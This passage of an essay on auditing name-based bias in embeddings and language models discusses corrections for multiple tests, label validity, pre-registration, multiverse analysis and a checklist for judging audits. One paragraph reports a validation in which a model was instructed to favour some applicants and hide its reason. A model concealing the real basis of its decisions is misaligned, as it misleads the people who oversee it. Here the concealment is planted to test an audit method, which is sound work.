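According to the caption, "n.s." in the results tables covers both concepts that had no significant effect and concepts that were never proposed for a given model. A bias marked "n.s." may therefore not have been tested. The appendix suggests that this rarely explains a difference between models, since all the models in a task started from the same list of concepts. But a concept missing from that list may not have been tested for any model in the task.

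In the hiring task, for example, the proposing model suggested age as a concept. The edits changed the dates of past jobs to signal the applicant's age, but this also changed how much experience the applicant had. None of the sampled pairs therefore passed the quality check, and the team dropped the concept. The missing row for age is not evidence that the models treat older applicants fairly.

The abbreviation "verb.", which marks concepts that a model mentioned as a reason, is also ambiguous. The caption describes these as significant effects, but the procedure removes such concepts before testing them. For the six models in the paper's breakdown, 47% of the cases without a reported effect dropped out because the model gave the concept as a reason in its ordinary answers, 36% dropped out because it did so when its decisions on the two versions differed, and the other 17% were not significant.

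Chance also affects an audit's results. The team ran the loan task five times with Gemma 3 12B, using a different random seed each time. They found a gender bias in all five runs, a preference for proficient English in four and a preference for minority ethnicity in two. An auditor who ran the task only once could easily have missed the effect of ethnicity.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The audit detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. But these biases came from the audit's own list of concepts, so the check does not test whether the proposing model would have generated them.

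A longer list of concepts also makes real effects harder to detect. In one comparison with previous research, the team tested 281 concepts on a smaller model. Its loan approval rate was 2.2 points higher for women, but the difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.003). The one effect that the paper reports as significant has a p-value of 0.001, which is above 0.05 / 281, or 0.00018, and would pass only with a divisor of 50 or less. Even in a careful audit, it can be unclear how many comparisons the correction covers, so auditors should report the divisor next to each threshold.

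### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is odd because every effect passed a test far stricter than the 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the 67% as evidence that the effects are not just noise, but do not explain why the other 17 intervals include zero.

The likely reason is that the test accounts for the pairing of the two versions and the intervals don't. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 applications, each in a male and a female version. It approves only the female version of 53 and only the male version of 17, and treats both versions of the other 930 the same. The approval rates differ by 3.6 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.00002. If the model approves about half of all applications, an interval that treats the versions as two separate groups of 1,000 people runs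 from −0.8 to 8.0 points. An interval for paired data runs from 2.0 to 5.2 points.

The published figures fit this explanation. The interval for QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, but the reported p-value is 0.0000006. The intervals are probably too wide, so the 17 effects whose intervals include zero are not doubtful for that reason alone.

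As with any search, the effects that pass the strict thresholds will tend to look larger than they are. Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect sizes lower bounds because the thresholds suppress borderline results, but that reduces the number of findings without shrinking the effects that pass.

### Whether the labels hold for new examples

Much of the 2026 evidence on machine-written labels comes from research on how language models work internally. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal vectors into thousands of features, each active for only some texts. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label such as "Olympic athletes". This is much like naming a cluster after reading its most central names.

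*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested such labels on 300 sentences. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described the content. These features should also be active for the same content in other forms. Serbian is a useful test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. The table gives the share of cases in which a feature was not active, for an early and a late layer of Gemma 3 27B.

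| Form of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the late layer, features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as reworded English. The labels mostly fitted the examples from which the labeller wrote them, so reading those examples would not have revealed the problem. Karne acknowledges that the selection favoured English and Russian, which exaggerates the gap with Serbian. This bias cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets. Similarly, a label based on Dashaun and Jamell might not fit most of the other names in cluster F11.

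*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) compares machine labels with known categories in five data sets. In 75% to 88% of clusters, a language model's most frequent label matched the true main category. That category covered 63% to 80% of a cluster's members on average, so even a correct name would misdescribe an average of at least a fifth of them.

*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Two other language models relabeled the same clusters, and their labels grouped the clusters much as the original ones had, with agreement of 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. The choice of labelling model therefore made little difference in that study. But agreement does not establish accuracy, because models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes. The two labelling models in Karne's study led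 to nearly the same results, including the failures in Serbian. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) likewise warns that "stability is not quality", although it found that a fixed list of themes makes repeated analyses of customer comments more consistent.

Testing and revising a label may improve it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system that first labelled a feature as knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, then tested it with new prompts and found that it responded to informal French. A revised label scored best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. However, these percentages could be high even if revision did not improve the labels, because the system made up to four revisions. If the original and four revised labels were equally good, a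 revised one would score best 80% of the time.

### Recording, freezing and checking the labels

An auditor who uses a language model to propose group names should record every label it produces, including duplicates and rejected ones, along with the prompt, the model version and the definition or edit behind each label. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) sets a useful standard by counting both the hypotheses that a method generates and those that pass a corrected test on new data. If the labels describe clusters of names, the auditor should give the model the names but not the words associated with them, so that the same data isn't used twice.

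The auditor should then freeze the list, preferably in a dated public record, before anyone sees a test result. The list should include the exact wording, the direction of each comparison and a rule for combining labels that mean the same thing. With such a rule, the six gender concepts would have given one answer per model.

A second labeller also needs to check each label on new items. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write labels based on one set of articles, and each tests the other's labels on a separate set. The tests include texts that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. These texts matter because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, examples that activate a feature cannot show whether a label is specific to it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of "plural nouns",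 which can be true of two features and so cannot distinguish them. "Women's names" would have the same weakness as a label for F1, since F2 is also 98% female.

To check the label "Black men's names" for F11, an auditor could set aside 50 of the cluster's names before the labelling and mix them with 25 names each from F3, which contains many Black women's names, and F12, which consists mostly of white men's names. A second model would see only the label and the 100 names and decide which names fit the label. Guessing would be right about half the time, give or take about 10 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be weak evidence for the label. The auditor should also repeat the check with another cluster's label, as *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) does for features. If the wrong label scores just as well, the second model may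 be using a shortcut in the test data, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) documents.

A label that passes describes how language models classify the names, so claims about people with these names still require population records. If a label fails, the auditor should report the cluster without a group name. Asking the model for new labels until one passes would start another uncounted search.

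## Fixing the groups in advance, and what to do when that is not possible

Freezing the group names removes one of the choices an auditor can make after seeing the results. Pre-registration covers the others too, because the auditor publishes a dated record of the groups, hypotheses and planned analysis before running any test. The practice is common in medicine and psychology but has been rare in research on language technology. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reports that a search of the field's main archive found four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared a registration of their own.

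### What a registered audit records

On a standard registration form, researchers state whether the data already exist, what they expect to find, how they will measure it, how many cases they will collect and which they will exclude. The registration for an audit of name clusters needs more detail, because many small choices can change which group the main finding is about.

The plan below is an invented example. A company uses an embedding to match résumés with jobs, and its auditors have a list of 6,000 first names. They clustered a random half of the list and explored it freely. They noticed that cluster 7 is close to crime words and contains many names common among Black men. They registered the plan before looking at the other half.

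| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Attributes and categories | Race (Black, white, Hispanic, Asian), with sex and decade of birth as controls. The records contain neither religion nor caste, so the audit makes no claim about them. |
| Data source | Voter files for race, birth records for sex and year of birth. A second run uses race figures from mortgage applications, and the report gives both results. |
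| Name list | The 3,000 names not yet examined (file attached). Spelling variants are in the same half. Each name counts once. |
| Clusters | The 12 clusters that k-means found in the first half, with random seed 20 and the best of 50 starts. Each new name joins the cluster with the nearest centre. |
| Naming rule | Cluster 7 keeps the name "Black" if the odds that a bearer is Black are at least twice the average odds for the 3,000 names. |
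| Word sets | 40 crime words and 40 words for skilled occupations (attached, with the source of each list). |
| Primary comparisons | Among names of the same sex and decade, are names with a higher Black share (1) closer to the crime words and (2) further from the skilled occupations? |
| Correction | 9,999 shuffles of the race figures among names of the same sex and decade. The larger of the two results in each shuffle sets the 5% threshold. |
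| Smallest effect of interest | 0.3 standard deviations of closeness between names that only Black people have and names that no Black people have. |
| Amendments | Each change carries a date and a reason. Once the tests have run, the original results stay in the report and any new analysis counts as exploratory. |

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, so anyone who uses the same seed and software should get the same clusters. The plan keeps the naming rule separate from the comparisons because they test different things. If cluster 7 fails the rule but the first comparison succeeds, the auditors can report an association with Black names but can't describe cluster 7 as Black.

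The auditors also have to check that they could detect an effect of 0.3. Suppose the Black share varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 among names of the same sex and decade. The standard error of the difference is then 1 / (0.2 × √3,000), or 0.09 standard deviations. After correcting for two tests, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28, so an effect of 0.3 is just large enough to detect.

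A finding of "no meaningful difference" is harder to get. The auditors can report it only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be within about 0.1 of zero. An estimate of 0.15 would be inconclusive.

Plans usually change, and van Miltenburg and colleagues accept deviations as long as the final report lists and explains them. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), a recent study of Chilean surnames, offers a practical example. Before testing the main set of language models, Abdullah X took digital fingerprints of the prompts, the list of models and the analysis plan. A digital fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When technical problems arose, Abdullah X made amendments without looking at the main results and documented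 them. A fingerprint shows that a plan is unaltered, but it proves when the plan was made only if somebody else holds a dated copy.

### Where the list of attributes can come from

New York City's Local Law 144 provides one ready-made list of groups. The law forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to calculate selection rates for the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, audits must cover at least sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these.

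When the city adopted the rule, the federal form had seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes. That makes nine single categories and 14 combinations, or 23 groups. An auditor who adopts this list knows how many groups to correct for and had no part in choosing them. But the list omits age, religion, disability and national origin, all of which US employment law also covers. It would have had no label for the cluster around Yael and Moses. Some of its categories also don't suit an audit of names, since no first name reliably indicates that a person is of "two or more races".

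Discrimination law as a whole provides a longer list, but it covers only the characteristics that one country's legislators have chosen to protect. It may omit social class, for example, which names can strongly indicate.

Copying the attributes from earlier audits is the easiest option and probably the worst, because the new audit will miss biases against any group the earlier ones left out. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2019) found that 28 papers on bias in word embeddings mostly covered gender and race. Only about 10% mentioned attributes such as age or religion, and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Rozado then tested the neglected attributes in seven public embeddings, using a dictionary of 3,623 positive and negative words. The embeddings tended to place older people, working-class and middle-class people, Muslims and political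 conservatives closer to the negative words.

People from affected communities can suggest attributes that appear in neither the law nor the literature, such as caste or a regional minority. They can also say which names indicate those attributes, as one of UBE's inventors could for the Israeli cluster. Which attributes they leave out depends on whom the auditor asks. Small or unorganised groups may have no obvious representative, and members of a group may disagree about its boundaries. Often no records exist for the suggested attributes. The auditor can still list these in the plan as untested, so that readers don't assume the audit checked them and found no bias.

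### Why fixing the attributes is not enough

Two auditors can both register "gender" and still disagree about the result because they chose different words to represent women or housework. Researchers call these seed words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of them from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and many gave no clear reason for their choice.

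Some of the lists could create the association they were supposed to measure. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so women's names would probably lie close to it even if the training text did not link women with housework. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may occur more often in text about some groups than others. The surnames Harris and Robinson appeared both in a list meant to represent Black Americans and in one meant to represent white Americans.

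Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters. They trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close words for women were to unpleasant words, using six published lists of words for women. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography, so a researcher comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions depending on the list.

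Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work, rewriting all the code because the original was not public. Most results held, including the large differences between lists of words for women. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that the more similar two word lists are, the less well they define a direction that separates two groups. The reproduction found the same trend in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but one of its two measures did not show it in the book reviews.

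Other choices are less of a concern. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings on each text with each of two algorithms, changing only the random seed. Most words kept similar gender scores, but rare words were less stable, so scores for rare names may be less reliable. The scoring formula mattered more. Three common formulas agreed poorly by the study's measure of consistency, although their scores for the same words had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. Switching formulas is therefore probably more likely to change the size of a finding than to reverse it.

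Rozado's results are also more reassuring. Removing a random quarter of the words that defined each group hardly changed the associations, and long lists of names could lose three quarters of their entries with little effect. But these results are averages over 500 random removals and seven embeddings, so they do not show how far a single removal could change a result. Deleting words from a list is also a milder test than replacing it with someone else's list. When Rozado used the WEAT's 50 pleasant and unpleasant words instead of a large dictionary, a slight association between women and positive words disappeared.

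The study by Abdullah X shows the same sensitivity in language models from 2026. The models divided 100 points among possible status levels for each surname. GPT-5.4 Nano gave ten elite Chilean surnames 6.0 more high-status points than ten common surnames, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.083). Compared with ten rare surnames, the difference was 7.9 points, which was significant (p = 0.023). The attribute, the model and the elite surnames were the same in both comparisons, so an auditor who had registered only "social status" could have reported either result.

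### The case for and against registration

According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, registration is valuable mainly because it separates exploration from testing. Without a plan, researchers make many reasonable decisions in response to the data, and neither they nor their readers can tell which decisions produced the result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome. This would be useful for audits because a company that commissions an audit has an obvious preference for certain results.

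They acknowledge that a plan can leave gaps and that a dishonest researcher can register a study after running it, or register several versions. Some registries also let researchers keep a plan private, in one case indefinitely. This may protect an academic from losing an idea to a rival, but a company could use it to register five audits and publish only the one that cleared its product. Audit plans should therefore be public from the start.

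Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the objections to preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Registration might steer researchers towards safe hypotheses they expect to confirm, or make them defend a prediction they have put on record. Researchers might also look at the data first and register only what they already know to be there. In the paper's example, Hippocrates has two theories about wounded soldiers, examines the soldiers, and registers only the theory that fits.

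The last objection is particularly serious for embeddings. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that registration is usually still worthwhile when a data set is public, as long as nobody has seen the system's output. But in an audit of w2v, the output is the vectors, and anyone can download them and run every test before writing a plan. A convincing registration therefore needs something the auditor has not seen, such as a new embedding or a set of names that a third party has withheld. Otherwise the auditor can only disclose what they already knew, and the forms that van Miltenburg and colleagues propose include a question about how familiar researchers are with the data.

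Søgaard and colleagues also note that a negative claim is harder to establish than a positive one. One good experiment can show that a technique works somewhere, but showing that it works nowhere takes more than one. Likewise, when a registered audit finds no bias, the result supports a claim about the registered names and words, not about the whole embedding.

They propose requiring registration only for research that tests a hypothesis in an area where errors have serious consequences, and letting researchers reclassify a study as exploratory if their plans change. They name legal and medical decision systems as high-risk areas. An audit that clears a hiring tool for use surely belongs in the same category, so even these sceptics give good reasons to register it. A researcher looking for patterns in w2v would not have to register, provided the paper described the results as exploratory.

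A more basic objection is that a fixed list defeats the purpose of a method like UBE, which is meant to find groups nobody thought of. The statisticians Gelman and Loken, whom van Miltenburg and colleagues quote, write that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time". This is true, and a longer list would not solve the problem, because it would still contain only groups somebody had thought of, and each addition would weaken the other tests.

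### Finding groups in one part of the data and testing them in another

The usual response is to split the data, as Holstege and colleagues did for the Dutch student grants. The auditor explores the first part freely, registers the most interesting groups, and then tests only those groups on the second part.

The Chilean study followed this pattern with new prompts instead of held-back names. In an exploratory phase of 5,180 prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini gave elite surnames about 17 more high-status points than common ones, but treated applicants from the two groups almost the same. Abdullah X then fixed a new design before testing eight models to see whether this mismatch was general. The second phase reused the ten elite surnames from the first, so it didn't test whether other elite surnames would give the same results.

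The two-stage design makes real associations harder to detect. Suppose an association is strong enough that a single planned test on all the names would detect it 80% of the time, and that the auditor is willing to consider 44 group names. The table compares three ways of testing for it, assuming for simplicity that the 44 tests are independent.

| Method | Chance of detecting the association |
|---|---|
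| Test only the right group, using all the names | 80% |
| Test all 44 groups on all the names, with a Bonferroni correction | 33% |
| Pick the strongest of 44 groups in one half, then test it in the other half | 17% |

In the third method, the real association has only a 33% probability of ranking first in the first half, because any of 43 chance results could rank above it. When it does rank first, the test on the second half detects it about 51% of the time. The method therefore detects it about 17% of the time overall.

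An auditor who can list all the group names in advance should therefore usually test them on all the data and correct for the number of names. The two-stage design is worth its drawbacks when nobody can count the alternatives, such as when an expert or a language model proposes names after studying the clusters. The odds may be better than 17% in practice, because an expert can reject a chance result that makes no sense and the auditor can register several candidates instead of one.

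Splitting the names has other drawbacks. A group with few names may not form a cluster in either half. If the registered group fails its test, the auditor can't pick another group from the first half and test it on the same reserved names without correcting for the first attempt. Somebody also has to keep the reserved names away from the auditor, which is easier if that person doesn't work for the auditor.

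### Rerunning an audit that is already finished

It is too late to pre-register an audit that has already taken place, but a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, can show how much its conclusion depends on the auditor's choices. The analyst lists every choice and the defensible options for each, repeats the analysis for every combination of options, and reports all the results.

For an audit of names, the list might include five naming rules, two sources of race figures, two ways of counting (names or people), three choices for the number of clusters, and vectors with or without whitening. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, or 1,200 with ten random seeds for each. The five naming rules applied earlier to the w2v clusters were a small multiverse of this kind. The group linked to "aggravated robbery" was white men under two of the rules and Black men under the other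 three.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, carried out a much larger analysis. They trained models to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and combined nine design choices to get 61,440 versions. They then evaluated each version in 28 ways, for instance comparing every racial group separately or merging all minorities into one group, and using all the test data or only one city. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1.

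For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation produced scores at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 when the researchers compared all racial groups on the full test data, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation. Simson and colleagues point out that a company could use this freedom for fairness hacking.

Much of this spread probably arises because some groups are tiny. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the training data. With only a handful of test cases from such a group, chance alone can push the largest gap towards 1. Merging the minorities removes this noise but can hide real differences. Simson and colleagues also included some options that they strongly discourage, such as leaving small groups out of the evaluation. An audit should restrict its multiverse to choices that a careful auditor might make, or the spread will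 look worse than it is.

In the design of the models, how to divide the data into training and test sets and which score to count as a positive prediction accounted, alone or in combination, for about 77% of the variation in fairness. A random 1% of the models, about 600, was enough to identify the influential decisions almost perfectly, so an auditor with limited computing power can run a random sample of the combinations.

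Clustering settings can also be varied. Algorithm Audit examined a model that classifies Twitter posts as true or false, using an earlier version of the clustering tool it later applied to Dutch student grants. Parie, Voogt and Persson, in *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan*, report that the model more often classified true posts as false when they came from a cluster of users with verified profiles and many followers, and more often classified false posts as true when they came from another cluster. They repeated the analysis with 162 combinations of settings, which produced over 1,000 clusterings, and the combined results agreed with the original findings.

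Combining several clusterings is much better than relying on a single run, but the combined result does not show how many of them disagreed. According to the OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024), the first cluster had 249 members and an error gap of 8 percentage points, while the second had 46 members and a gap of 13 points. Disagreement between clusterings matters most for the second cluster, where the gap amounts to at most six cases.

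The team named the clusters carefully, describing them by recorded features such as verified profiles and numbers of followers. It then asked a commission of six experts whether these features were linked to any legally protected group. The commission found no direct link but warned that the features could stand in for socio-economic status. It judged the risk of discrimination to be low, but nobody could test this informed opinion because the audit had no demographic records.

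The share of a multiverse that supports a conclusion depends on which combinations the auditor includes, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. If three of five naming rules point to Black men, adding two more relative rules would change the count to five of seven without any new evidence. The combinations also use the same data, so an association that arose by chance in the training text can appear in all 1,200 of them. Agreement across a multiverse rules out the auditor's choices as the explanation, but not chance or a flaw that all the combinations share.

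### From an association to a decision

Even a correctly named association that passes all these checks may have no effect on what a system does. Abdullah X tested this with the Chilean surnames. Eight language models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name, always with the same qualifications.

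The associations were often strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points out of 100 than common ones. But Gemini, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max all scored applicants with the two kinds of surname almost identically. For these five models, the data ruled out a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations, the limit set beforehand. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to the limit to rule out such a difference, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames.

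Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. The five models with precise results are better evidence. They show that a model can associate a name with high status without using that association when it has real qualifications to judge. Abdullah X also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which found no reliable correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in the applications that use them.

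Decisions can also change in ways that a test of status associations would not reveal. Qwen 3.7 Max gave applicants lower scores when it was given any surname, by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare ones.

These results come from models that read an application and then judge it. Some résumé-matching tools instead rank candidates by cosine similarity, so the embedding's geometry directly determines the ranking. An association in such an embedding is more worrying, but a name is only a small part of a résumé. The auditor can measure the name's effect by changing it on complete résumés and counting how many candidates move on or off the shortlist.

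### A checklist for judging a published audit

1. **When did the auditors choose the group names?** Look for a dated plan that someone else holds. If there is none, treat each name as a hypothesis.
2. **What share of each cluster belongs to the named group?** The report should give this figure, the average for the full list and the source of the records.
3. **Would another reasonable rule change the name?** Apply a majority rule and a relative rule to the published figures. If the group in the headline changes, report the cluster's composition instead of a group name.
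4. **How many groups, word sets and embeddings did the auditors try?** Multiply the number of tests by 0.05 to see how many findings to expect by chance, and check that the correction covers all of them.
5. **Did a test use the demographic records?** A p-value for a cluster and its words is not enough.
6. **What else do the names have in common?** Look for comparisons among names of similar sex, age and frequency.
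7. **Who chose the words, and why?** Remove any word that refers to the group itself, such as "mom" in a list about housework, and check whether a second list gives a similar result.
8. **If the auditors found nothing, what could they have found?** They should state the smallest difference they could detect.
9. **How much do the results vary with the settings?** Ask for the full range of results, since an average can hide the runs that disagree.
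10. **Is the claim about an association or a decision?** A claim about hiring or lending needs a test in which only the name changes and the system makes the decision.
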